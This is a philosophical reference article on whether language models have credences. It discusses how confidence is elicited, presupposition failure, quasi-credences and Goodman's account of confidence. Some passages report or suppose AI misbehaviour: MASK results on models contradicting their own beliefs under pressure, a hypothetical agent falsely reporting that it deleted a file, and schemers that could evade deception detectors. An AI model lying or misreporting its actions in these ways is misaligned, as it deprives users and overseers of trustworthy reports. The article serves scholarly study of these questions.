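# The presupposition error objection to attributing credences to large language models

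## What the objection says

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Researchers who test such models often say that a model is, for example, 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, or surer of one answer than of another. These statements are credence attributions. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 to 1, and a proposition is what a sentence claims to be the case. According to the presupposition error objection, all credence attributions to language models fail because they take for granted that the models have credences, and the models have none. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raised this worry in 2024, in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models*, but did not claim to have established it.

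### Credences

The term "credence" comes from the study of human belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident in some possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, classes credence as a belief-like attitude, along with belief, disbelief and certainty. Attributing such an attitude to someone describes how she takes the world to be, without implying anything about how she feels about it or how good her reasons are.

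One old way to interpret the number is as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* would regard 75 cents as fair for a contract that pays a dollar if he did. Bayesian epistemologists add that credences ought to obey the rules of probability, so credences over a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold should sum to 1. People break this norm. A person who gives 0.7 to Fincher having directed the film and 0.5 to his not having directed it would ordinarily still count as having two credences, even though they sum to 1.2.

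### From a text to output probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens according to how relevant they are. For example, in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

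At the end the network produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The results, which are all positive and add up to 1, are the model's output probabilities. Each is the probability that a particular token comes next. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Yes", with a logit of 2, and "No", with a logit of 0. With these logits, "Yes" gets a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.88 at 1, and 0.73 at 2.

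To produce text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Given the prompt "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the first draw might be "99" and the next "%". The probability of that two-token reply is the probability of "99" multiplied by the probability of "%" given "99". Users can also restrict the draw with top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p.

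Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, which makes it a usable chatbot.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities concern the next token, whereas a credence attaches to a whole proposition. A probability of 0.88 on "Yes" describes how a text is likely to continue, and it takes a further step to treat it as confidence that Fincher directed a film. Pretraining rewards next-token prediction, but Millière and Buckner warn that it is also a mistake to infer that prediction is all a trained model does. The objection therefore needs more support than a description of softmax.

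### Three ways to assign a number

The most direct technique is to ask the model for a probability. A researcher enters the question about Fincher, the model returns "95%", and the researcher records a credence of 0.95. In a common variant, the model first answers a factual question, and the researcher then asks for the probability that the answer is correct.

Another technique is to count replies. The researcher runs the prompt "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a hundred times and records 0.75 if 75 of the replies are yes. Open questions need more work because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, draw 16 replies to each question, have a language model group those that mean the same thing, and take a group's share of the usable replies as the confidence in that answer.

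A researcher with access to the output probabilities can also read them directly. She prompts the model to judge the claim true or false, then divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has probability 0.6, "False" has 0.2 and the remaining 0.2 is spread over other tokens, the result is 0.75.

All of these procedures yield an elicited probability, which in this reference means a number obtained from a model, whether or not it reflects a credence. Matta and colleagues are unusually explicit about the assumptions needed to infer a credence from such a number. Asking the model, or having it verify its own answer, requires accurate introspection. Counting requires that the spread of replies match the model's credence, which they say researchers usually assume without stating. Both conditions concern whether the number matches a credence, so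 they apply only if the model has one.

### The argument

A statement presupposes whatever it takes for granted. "Anna's brother lives in Leeds" and "Anna's brother does not live in Leeds" both presuppose that Anna has a brother, so denying the first statement doesn't remove the assumption. Negative findings about language models can also carry assumptions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that when models report "their credence in a given claim", the numbers break elementary rules of probability. That wording still presupposes that there is a credence to report.

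Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Credence attributions to language models are literal claims of fact about the models.
2. Every such claim presupposes that the model in question has credences.
3. Language models have no credences.
4. Therefore all credence attributions to language models fail.

Premise 1 is needed because a figurative attribution could be true of a system with no credences, as it would be if "the model is 75% confident" were only shorthand for "75 of 100 replies were affirmative". Premise 2 extends the failure to every attribution. Attributions of 0.95 and 0.05 rest on the same assumption, as does the comparison between a more confident model and a less confident one, so changing the number would not help. Premise 3 is that this assumption is false. The word "fail" in the conclusion is deliberately loose because philosophers disagree on whether a false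 presupposition makes a statement false or leaves it without a truth value. A view like this, on which a whole class of factual statements goes wrong through a shared false assumption, is called an error theory.

Some researchers use the word "credence" without making the kind of claim premise 1 describes. Matta and colleagues define a model's confidence as "its credence" that an answer is correct, but they say they use this credence as a standard for comparison, without assuming that the model's actual state can be represented that way. The objection therefore doesn't apply to their definition, though it still applies to researchers who report what a model is confident of without such a qualification.

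Related arguments would apply to more than confidence scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie, which requires establishing what a model believes before classifying a statement as a lie. It acknowledges in an appendix that attributing beliefs to language models "remains a subject of debate". Belief is all-or-nothing, while credence comes in degrees, so a system could perhaps have one without the other. But if a model had no beliefs, a test for lies would rest on a false presupposition, as a confidence score would if the model had no credences.

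### What Keeling and Street claim

Keeling and Street defend premise 1, at least as a general rule. They hold that scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally and express beliefs that can be true or false. They accept the dependence in premise 2 but do not assert premise 3. They hold that it is "at least plausible" that language models have credences and that the evidence is inconclusive.

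Keeling and Street look for something that credences would explain. They set aside a model's own reports of confidence for now, because training makes a model reproduce human ways of talking. People talk about how sure they are, so a model might produce such reports whether or not it had credences. Keeling and Street think an inference to the best explanation would make a better case. Their example is a model that moves through a simulated environment by text commands such as "move left" and afterwards describes the layout. Internal degrees of confidence about the surroundings would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language that happen to be good enough for the task. They judge that nobody has yet shown why the first explanation should be favoured over the second.

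Keeling and Street give some weight to probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, which can predict at better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that the network carries information about truth, but it doesn't settle what sort of attitude, if any, the network has. A system with desires whose strength happened to track the truth would give the same result, and even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. They conclude that the commitment to credences in language models is "metaphysically suspect", and that this gives rise to a "non-trivial concern" that the attributions are systematically false, but they don't claim that the attributions are in fact false.

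The journal *Inquiry* published the paper in 2025. In a later paper, *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) critically examine arguments that aim to debunk AI mentality, so it would be a mistake to read Keeling and Street as committed sceptics. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, which was not clearly true of early models. It also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that any is evidence of belief. Premise 3 is harder to take for granted than it was in 2024, but the study does not refute it.

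### A strong version and a weak one

The objection has a strong and a weak version, which are easy to confuse. In the strong version, which is the numbered argument, the attributions fail because language models lack credences. The weak version replaces premise 3 with the claim that nobody has shown that language models have credences, and its conclusion is that the attributions are unwarranted. Unwarranted attributions may still be true, just as a colleague who says that Anna's brother lives in Leeds, without having found out whether she has a brother, may be right.

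Inconclusive evidence can support only the weak version. An attribution cannot be true unless the model has credences, so the probability that the attribution is true is at most the probability that the model has them. Someone who thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the model has credences can give at most 0.5 to "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*", however good the measurement. If she also thinks the measurement has a 0.8 chance of being right, supposing there is a credence to measure, her probability for the claim is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The figures are invented (Keeling and Street offer none), but at 0.4 she shouldn't assert the claim as a finding. She also can't assert that every claim of this kind fails, because she would need to think the chance that the model has credences is close to zero, and someone who finds credences in language models plausible doesn't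 think that.

The weak version relies on the premise that researchers should have evidence for an assumption before they report results that depend on it. This is a reasonable default, but it is too strict to apply in every case. Geneticists attributed inherited traits to genes for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of, and the success of those attributions was much of the reason to believe in genes. Keeling and Street compare their inference to the best explanation with the argument that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the unobservable things it describes were not roughly as described. If credence attributions explained enough, that success would likewise be evidence for them and could answer the weak version.

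### The separate worry about measurement

Keeling and Street devote much of the paper to another doubt, that models may have credences but the techniques fail to measure them. This doubt doesn't depend on the presupposition being false. The model's credence about Fincher might be 0.75 while its reply is "95%". The attribution would then describe a real credence but give the wrong number, as if Anna had a brother but he lived in York. Some attributions would still be true by luck, and a better technique would correct the rest. If the strong version of the objection is right, no technique could help. The weak version also differs from this doubt, because evidence that models have credences of some kind would answer it even if nobody could yet say what the values were.

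In practice the doubts are hard to separate because they draw on the same data. When counted replies break the rules of probability, Matta and colleagues say that either the model's credences are incoherent or the replies do not reflect them. A defender of the presupposition objection would add a third possibility, that the model may have no credences at all. A bad score alone does not show which explanation is correct.

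Readers of the secondary literature may see only the part about measurement. Millière and Buckner summarise the paper as an argument that all three techniques are unreliable, and do not mention the presupposition worry. The 2024 text is milder on counting. It says counting might work given a suitable temperature and sampling method, but that nobody has explained why credences should show up in the distribution of replies.

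## Whether the claims can be read or rewritten to avoid the presupposition

The objection's first premise is that researchers mean their credence attributions literally. The objection therefore doesn't apply to attributions that only report test results, and researchers who do mean theirs literally could replace them with claims that presuppose less.

### The case for a literal reading

A statement that a model is 75% confident has the form of a description, which Keeling and Street take as a defeasible reason to read it as one. Researchers also support such statements with experiments, which suggests that they think there is a fact to find.

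Researchers' use of experiments shows that they are making factual claims, but the facts needn't concern a state of mind. An experiment is also the right way to find out how many of a hundred replies were "yes". The case for a literal reading therefore depends mostly on an argument from elimination, in which Keeling and Street consider two non-literal readings and reject both.

One way to avoid the presupposition is to read credence attributions as shorthand for statements about next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street say this would be plausible if researchers attributed confidence only about tokens, for example about whether "Fincher" comes next in a text, but in practice they attribute confidence about many things besides text. This doesn't rule out the reading, because shorthand needn't have the same topic as the statement it abbreviates. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed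 *Fight Club*" could be short for "after the question 'Did Fincher direct Fight Club?', the model gives 'Yes' a probability of 0.75", which is about a token even though the question is about a film. A better argument against the reading is that "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" may yield a different probability, so the short statement has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the prompt, as a careful methods section does.

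The other reading is broader and covers elicited probabilities of every kind. Keeling and Street grant that this reading is enough for the practical aims of much of this research. If a chatbot attaches well-calibrated probabilities to its claims, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% are true, users know how far to rely on each claim, whether or not the chatbot has credences. Keeling and Street nevertheless reject the reading because the researchers say they want honest models, and this includes honesty about the model's own internal state. Stephanie Lin and colleagues (2022), whom Keeling and Street quote, point out that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street argue that anyone who worries about this assumes that the model has its own confidence to report.

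A model's stated confidence could be calibrated without being honest. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and attaches "70%" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if it was surer of some answers than of others, it has misreported its confidence in nearly all of them.

The argument rests on a few papers from 2021 to 2024, and their wording varies more than the conclusion suggests. Ye and colleagues (2024) are plainly literal when they compare models to students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of uncertainty. But Lampinen and colleagues (2022), whom Keeling and Street also quote, write only that a probability "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure", which is close to the reading that Keeling and Street reject. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write that they would "eventually" like to train honest systems, but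 a researcher can hope for that and still treat today's confidence scores only as useful numbers. Keeling and Street claim only a general rule, however, and such exceptions are compatible with it.

### A technical use of "belief"

Elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete, and at least one is missing. Jessica Hullman's January 2026 blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* retells, with some comic licence, a talk she had heard. The speaker gives language models medical decision tasks and uses their reported beliefs and decisions to infer a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are. The audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation" and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors", but each replacement draws a new objection. One listener asks whether the speaker just means a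 probability distribution, as in decision theory, and the speaker says yes.

In the comments, Hullman explains that "belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities elicited from an agent in a decision problem. She says she has never seen anyone object to the word when it is applied to an idealised agent in a theory. In this technical use, "the model's belief that the patient has the disease is 0.75" gives the value of a term in a formula. Keeling and Street rejected the elicited-probability reading because researchers want honest models, but someone using the sentence this way wants the utility function that fits the data.

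The technical use avoids the presupposition only while the number is treated as just a quantity in the formula. But the speaker also says that beliefs should have some correspondence to behaviour and that the study looks for it. If the number is meant to explain why the model chose one treatment over another, we can fairly ask which state of the model explains the choice.

### How recent papers use the words

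How papers from 2025 and 2026 use words like "credence" and "belief" depends largely on the researchers' aims. Matta and colleagues, who compare ways of scoring uncertainty, say they don't mean the words literally. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses belief throughout, but mostly the beliefs of Robin, a character who speaks in the prompts. It tests 12 models on Moore's paradox, the puzzle that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even when both halves are true. Models with reasoning switched on accepted such a sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet than when she asserted it. For an ordinary sentence, the difference was 6 points. This result doesn't require the models themselves to believe anything.

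Research on deception more often attributes beliefs to models literally. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that separating strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals. They warn that the facts may not determine what current models believe, but this warning also concerns literal beliefs.

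People who study the insides of networks differ in how they describe models' states. According to The Decoder, a magazine about AI, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that AI systems have credences as well as beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, more cautiously describe the field as a search for states "analogous to" beliefs and desires, and argue that its methods are too fragile to find them without more attention to behaviour. Keeling and Street take researchers to mean that models have the same kind of state as people do, and coin the word "schmedences" for states that merely resemble credences. The objection doesn't apply to researchers who claim only an analogue, because they are attributing schmedences.

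Keeling and colleagues defend the literal use. They argue that the ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives a defeasible basis for attributing undemanding ones, such as knowledge, belief and desire, to language models.

These papers show that premise 1 is false as a claim about every attribution but true of many that concern honesty and deception, though they are too few to show what share of attributions is literal. The objection should therefore be limited to the claim that all *literal* credence attributions fail. It is as strong as before against those, since one team's disclaimer doesn't make another team's claim non-literal.

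### Reporting only the numbers

The simplest way to rewrite a literal attribution is to report the elicited probability and the procedure that produced it. Research on calibration can be restated fully in these terms. To test calibration at 0.8, a researcher collects the answers with a recorded number of about 0.8 and counts how many are correct. If 160 out of 200 are, the model is well calibrated at that level. Error detection can be restated in the same way. If answers with low numbers are wrong more often, software can send those answers to a person for checking. Both tasks require a number for each answer and a way to tell which answers are right, but they don't require the model to have credences.

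Rewriting the claims to avoid the presupposition removes a kind of explanation. "The model hedged because it was unsure" becomes "the model tends to hedge when the number is low", which describes a correlation without giving a cause.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) advises on how to word claims about knowledge and belief. Shanahan is happy to say that a language model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, in the sense that an encyclopaedia does. He recommends treating "the model knows" as a figure of speech, like "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda". He sees no harm in such figures of speech when everyone understands them as shorthand, as when people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But he is concerned that language models are so good at conversation that users forget that "knows" is shorthand.

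His verbs don't work well for credences. An encyclopaedia either contains a sentence or doesn't; it can't, in any ordinary sense, contain one to degree 0.75. A writer following his advice would have to say instead that the model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 after a certain prompt.

Fictionalism would let people keep the wording of credence claims by treating it as make-believe that can still convey something true. For example, someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy pretends that Italy is a boot, but still conveys where Lecce is. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) develops a make-believe account of chatbots and connects it with what people learn from scientific instruments. For confidence scores, people would pretend that the model is a person who can be more or less sure, with a rule that it counts as 75% sure when 75 of 100 replies are "yes", so that calling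 it 75% sure conveys that count.

Treating claims about credences as pretence therefore saves the same research as rewriting them as plain reports of the numbers, and it keeps the sentences shorter. It doesn't help with conclusions that have to be true outside the pretence, such as "the model deceived its user". People who call Italy a boot to describe its shape don't search it for laces, so pretence is also a poor account of what researchers are doing when they search a network for credences.

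### Defining belief by a test

On the standard definition, someone lies when they make a statement they believe is false and intend their audience to accept it. Someone who says something false by mistake hasn't lied, so a list of a model's false answers, even with a probability beside each, doesn't show which were lies.

*The MASK Benchmark* deals with the presupposition by defining belief operationally, through a procedure for measuring it. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided that the answer fits its replies to related questions. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement. They then ask about the same matter three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies conflict, the researchers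 record "no belief" and do not count a lie. Otherwise they compare the statement made under pressure with the recorded belief. Of two models released by early 2025, Grok 2 contradicted its recorded belief in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

Whether or not these models have beliefs, under pressure they often contradicted answers that they gave consistently without it. This matters to anyone who uses a model to draft press statements. The claim that the models *lied* still presupposes beliefs, and the researchers argue that models do have them "in a meaningful sense". Their procedure is meant to measure beliefs that they take to exist, so it doesn't remove the presupposition. It also doesn't test for intention, which they built into the scenarios.

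The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to reduce the pressure on it. Its replies agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary, but it isn't strong evidence of belief, because a model trained on human dialogue might produce a fitting confession without having believed anything.

The label "lie" can also be wrong for a model that does have beliefs. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes. If the belief does change, the model may give two different answers and be sincere both times. A model may also take a prompt as an instruction to play a part, and an actor isn't lying when his lines contradict what he believes. The benchmark's designers tried to exclude obvious role-play and prompts that present new evidence, but Smith and colleagues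 use one of its scenarios to illustrate how hard role-play is to rule out.

The definition covers only all-or-nothing belief. A researcher could extend it by defining a model's confidence as the average probability it states over many neutral prompts. That average would vary less than the probability stated in a single reply, but it would still be an elicited probability, and calling it "confidence" wouldn't make it a credence.

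### Quasi-credences

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that the models people converse with have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". On his definition, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, its behaviour can be read as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of real belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term.

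The definition extends to degrees, so a system has a quasi-credence of 0.75 in *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in *p*. This leaves open whether the system also has a real credence. The claim that models have *only* quasi-credences therefore needs a separate argument, though the prefix "quasi-" is easily mistaken for a denial of real credences.

Quasi-credences preserve more of the original claim than a bare number does, because they connect different kinds of behaviour. If a coding model quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux, one can predict which libraries it will call. If it has a quasi-credence of 0.75 that a file is in a certain folder, one can expect it to look there first but check before overwriting anything.

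Attributing a quasi-credence also assumes that the model's behaviour is coherent enough to interpret. Suppose a model says that it is 95% sure Fincher directed the film but accepts bets only at prices that would suit an agent who is 60% sure. A scheme based on the model's words gives 0.95, one based on its bets gives 0.6, and one that requires the two to agree gives no quasi-credence. So an attribution of a quasi-credence can fail for much the same reason as an attribution of a credence. With quasi-credences, though, a researcher who has stated her scheme can test the assumption by experiment, without first settling what it takes to have a mind.

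Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too fragile to be worth much, since a model's quasi-beliefs may invert as soon as a user tells it to act as a villain. This is a problem for claims about what a model quasi-believes in general, but less so for claims about an instance, meaning the model together with one particular text in its context window. Chalmers himself associates the entities that people talk to with threads of conversation, and a quasi-belief that lasts for one conversation can still explain what happens in it. However, if credences are attributed to instances, a single figure for a whole model's confidence becomes an average over many instances.

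### Whether a quasi-credence is enough for lying and deception

By analogy with lying, a system quasi-lies when it states *p*, has a low quasi-credence in *p*, and behaves in a way that can be interpreted as aiming to make the hearer believe *p*. Here "states" means only that the system produces the sentence, since some philosophers, as Zheng and colleagues note, doubt that a model can assert anything. To apply the definition, a researcher needs evidence of the quasi-credence other than the suspect statement, because saying *p* is ordinarily a sign of believing it.

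A model's other actions can supply that evidence. For example, an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) might tell its user that it has deleted a file and then keep reading from it. Continuing to read the file makes sense for a system with a low quasi-credence that the file is gone, but reporting the deletion doesn't. If the agent does this whenever a requested deletion would interfere with its task, the user has a good practical reason to distrust its reports, whether or not it has any real beliefs.

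A similar approach works for honesty about confidence. A researcher can infer the quasi-credence from a model's choices, leaving out its self-reports, and then compare it with the model's stated confidence. The model that states 95% but bets as if its confidence were 60% fails this test even if its stated numbers are well calibrated. Quasi-credences therefore recover part of what the researchers quoted by Keeling and Street wanted beyond calibration, but only as agreement between a model's stated confidence and its choices.

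Deception research is harder to reinterpret in terms of quasi-beliefs. Chalmers admits, in a passage Congdon quotes, that quasi-beliefs are "cheap" and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Attributing them so freely may blur a distinction that Smith and colleagues need. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once outside. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. On a loose scheme of interpretation, it quasi-deceives its owner in either case. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical, and a stricter scheme could include such tests. That scheme would count a model as quasi-deceptive only if its behaviour varied with what its audience seemed to believe.

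A stricter scheme doesn't solve the problem for deception detectors that read a model's internal activations. Smith and colleagues want to know whether such detectors could work without behavioural evidence, because a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. Two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation have the same quasi-credences by definition. A real schemer would presumably behave differently from an honest model in some situation, perhaps one that nobody can safely stage, so its quasi-credences would differ too. But to catch the schemer beforehand, the detector has to pick up an internal state that corresponds to the quasi-credence and will help to produce the later behaviour. The definition of a quasi-credence doesn't imply that such a state exists. Anyone who relies on the detector is therefore assuming an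 internal state that plays much of the role of a belief or credence, which is very nearly the assumption that the term "quasi-credence" was supposed to avoid.

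## What a false presupposition does to a claim

If language models have no credences, a literal statement that one of them is 75% confident takes something false for granted, which philosophers call presupposition failure. Of the two classic views of presupposition failure, the statement is false on one and neither true nor false on the other. This difference affects the negative findings and comparisons that researchers publish alongside positive claims.

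### False, or neither true nor false

The stock example is "The present King of France is bald", spoken when France has no king. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, takes it to mean that one and only one entity is now King of France and that this entity is bald. The first part is false, so the whole sentence is false. "The present King of France is not bald" should then be true, yet no such king is among the things that are not bald. Russell answers that the negative sentence has two meanings. It is false if it means that France has a king who is not bald, and true if it means only that France has no bald king.

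Strawson's *On Referring* (1950) rejected this analysis. For Strawson, someone who calls the king bald implies that there is a king only in "a very special and odd sense" of "imply" (quoted in Cohen 2008). The speaker takes the king's existence for granted and doesn't assert it. If there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false, a view that goes back to Gottlob Frege in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the resulting definition, on which one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

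Russell replied that how to use "false" is "purely a verbal question", according to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*. Ordinary judgement doesn't settle whether a claim with a false presupposition is false. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* notes that Strawson's view is much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair", perhaps because anyone can look at the chair.

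On Russell's approach, "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" means "The model has a degree of confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it is 75%". If models have no credences, the sentence is false on Russell's approach and has no truth value on Strawson's.

### Negation, questions and conditionals

"Anna's brother lives in Leeds" implies that Anna has a brother and that he lives in England. If we deny the sentence, the first implication remains but the second doesn't. The first is a presupposition, and the second is an ordinary entailment, which only has to be true if the sentence is true. Linguists distinguish the two by putting a sentence inside a larger one and checking which implications remain.

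The table below applies the same test to the credence attribution. It compares the implication that the model has some degree of confidence on the matter with the implication that it is more than 50% confident.

| Form | Example | Implies some degree of confidence | Implies more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed it. | Yes | Yes |
| Negation | The model is not 75% confident that Fincher directed it. | Usually | No |
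| Question | Is the model 75% confident that Fincher directed it? | Usually | No |
| Conditional | If the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed it, it will answer without a web search. | Usually | No |

A speaker can sometimes cancel a claim's presupposition while denying the claim. "The model isn't 75% confident that Fincher directed it, because it has no confidence in anything" makes sense. Most people would also accept "My kettle isn't 75% confident that Fincher directed it" as true, though they would hear it as a joke. The presupposition is harder to cancel in reply to "How confident is the model?" Anyone who answers with a number accepts that the model has some degree of confidence, so a sceptic has to reject the question.

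Some conditionals don't carry the presupposition. "If the model has credences, it is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" states as a condition in its first half what the second half takes for granted. A cautious researcher could avoid the objection by reporting every result this way. But in the Strong Kleene system, a three-valued logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a conditional with a false first half is true whatever the value of the second. So if models have no credences, the report is true, but it would also be true with 5% in place of 75%.

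### Two descriptions of the failure

Keeling and Street describe the possible error in two ways. They first write that if models lack credences, the attributions are all "subject to a presupposition failure". They later describe the worry as being that the attributions are "systematically false". A positive attribution can fit both descriptions on Russell's view but not on Strawson's, which holds that a statement whose presupposition fails isn't false.

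"Systematically false" also can't describe every statement about a model's confidence, because if "The model is 75% confident" is false, its plain denial is true. Whether the denial is true for a model without credences depends on what the speaker means by "not", as the following table shows.

| Statement about a model that has no credences | Russell | Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| It is 75% confident. | False | Neither |
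| It is not 75% confident (its confidence is some other amount). | False | Neither |
| It is not 75% confident (there is no 75% confidence there, whether or not there is any other). | True | True |

The last row requires a kind of negation that turns a sentence without a truth value into a true one. Many theorists accept that English "not" sometimes works this way.

Suppose a researcher measures a model's confidence at 40% and writes that the model is not 75% confident. She means that it has some other level of confidence, so if the model has no credences, her claim fails along with the claim that it is 75% confident. A sceptic could correctly write the same sentence, meaning only that the model has no level of confidence to report. The objection therefore applies to negative results about calibration as well as positive ones, unless the author allows that the model may have no credences.

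The objection doesn't require a choice between Russell and Strawson if an attribution "fails" whenever it isn't true, and the conclusion is limited to statements that presuppose a credence. The conclusion then covers the first two rows on either view and excludes the sceptic's own denials.

### Confidence as a partial function

Goodman (2024), in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, offers truth conditions that make it possible to say exactly where an attribution fails. He uses a function conf(*A*, *w*, *p*), which takes an agent *A*, a possible world *w* (a complete way things could be, of which the actual world is one) and a proposition *p*. It returns the degree of confidence that *A* has in *w* that *p* is true. Three kinds of report are then true under these conditions:

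- "*A*'s degree of confidence that *p* is *d*" is true in *w* if and only if conf(*A*, *w*, *p*) = *d*.
- "*A* is more confident that *p* than that *q*" is true in *w* if and only if conf(*A*, *w*, *p*) > conf(*A*, *w*, *q*).
- "*A* is confident that *p*" is true in *w* if and only if conf(*A*, *w*, *p*) ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold that varies with the context of conversation.

The function is partial, meaning it returns nothing for some inputs. If *A* has no degree of confidence that *p*, conf(*A*, *w*, *p*) is undefined and none of these reports is true. Goodman's conditions leave open whether the reports are false or lack a truth value, so either side of the older dispute can accept the conditions.

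Having no defined credence is different from having a credence of 0. Someone with a credence of 0 that Fincher directed the film is certain that he didn't. A system for which the credence function is undefined isn't certain of anything, so a sceptic who recorded its credence as 0 would be attributing a credence to it, the mistake she accuses others of making.

The function can also be undefined for one proposition and defined for others. A woman who died in 1950 had degrees of confidence about the weather, but she had no degree of confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* because she had never heard of either. The presupposition error objection is the much broader claim that conf(*A*, *w*, *p*) is undefined for every proposition *p* whenever *A* is a language model and *w* is the actual world. One counterexample would refute it. If a model had credences about a card game described in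 its prompt, the general claim would be false, though "75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" could still fail because the model had no credence about Fincher.

The claim also depends on the other two inputs, the world and *A*. A claim about the actual world leaves open that a model nobody has built yet could have credences. *A* might be the model's weights or a single instance, and a sceptic who denies that either has credences needs an argument that covers both.

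### Probability without confidence

This report has so far used "confidence" and "credence" interchangeably, as most academic writing does. Goodman argues that they differ in meaning in ordinary English. In his example, Petra, Quinn and Rita are about to race, and Bob has bet on Quinn. Bob hears that Carl, an experienced track coach, thinks Petra will win. Bob can sensibly ask how confident Carl is that Petra will win, or how likely Carl thinks it is that Quinn will. But "How confident is he that Quinn will win?" sounds wrong because it seems to presuppose something false. Carl gives Quinn some probability of winning without having any degree of confidence that she will.

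Goodman concludes that people have a degree of confidence in a proposition if and only if they think it is true. The race example supports only a weaker rule, that people have no confidence in what they think is false. He bases the stronger rule partly on lotteries. A woman who knows that her ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing may not think that it *will* lose, only that it very probably will. If her degree of confidence that it will lose were 0.999, she would count as confident of it in most conversations, but it is odd to say that someone is confident of something she doesn't think is true.

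On Goodman's account, a degree of confidence in a proposition can also be lower than the proposition's probability. Ann is about to flip a fair coin until it lands heads, so the probability that it takes *n* flips is 0.5 to the power *n*. Goodman ranks the answers from most to least probable: one flip, two flips, three flips and so on. Ann's degree of confidence in a proposition is the probability of the longest run of answers from the top of this ranking that guarantees it. The proposition that it won't take exactly two flips has a probability of 0.75. The only run that guarantees it is "one flip", because the next answer, "two flips", contradicts it, so her degree of confidence is 0.5. The proposition that it will take at least two flips has a probability of 0.5, but no run from the top guarantees it, so she has no degree of confidence in it.

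This creates a problem for reports about language models, regardless of whether they have minds. Keeling and Street imagine a model that is asked a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* and answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. Suppose the model has matching subjective probabilities and thinks that the answer is Fincher. Then "The model is 25% confident that Tarantino directed it" has a false presupposition on Goodman's account, as it would if said of a person. "The model has a credence of 0.25 that Tarantino directed it" avoids this problem, provided that "credence" just means subjective probability.

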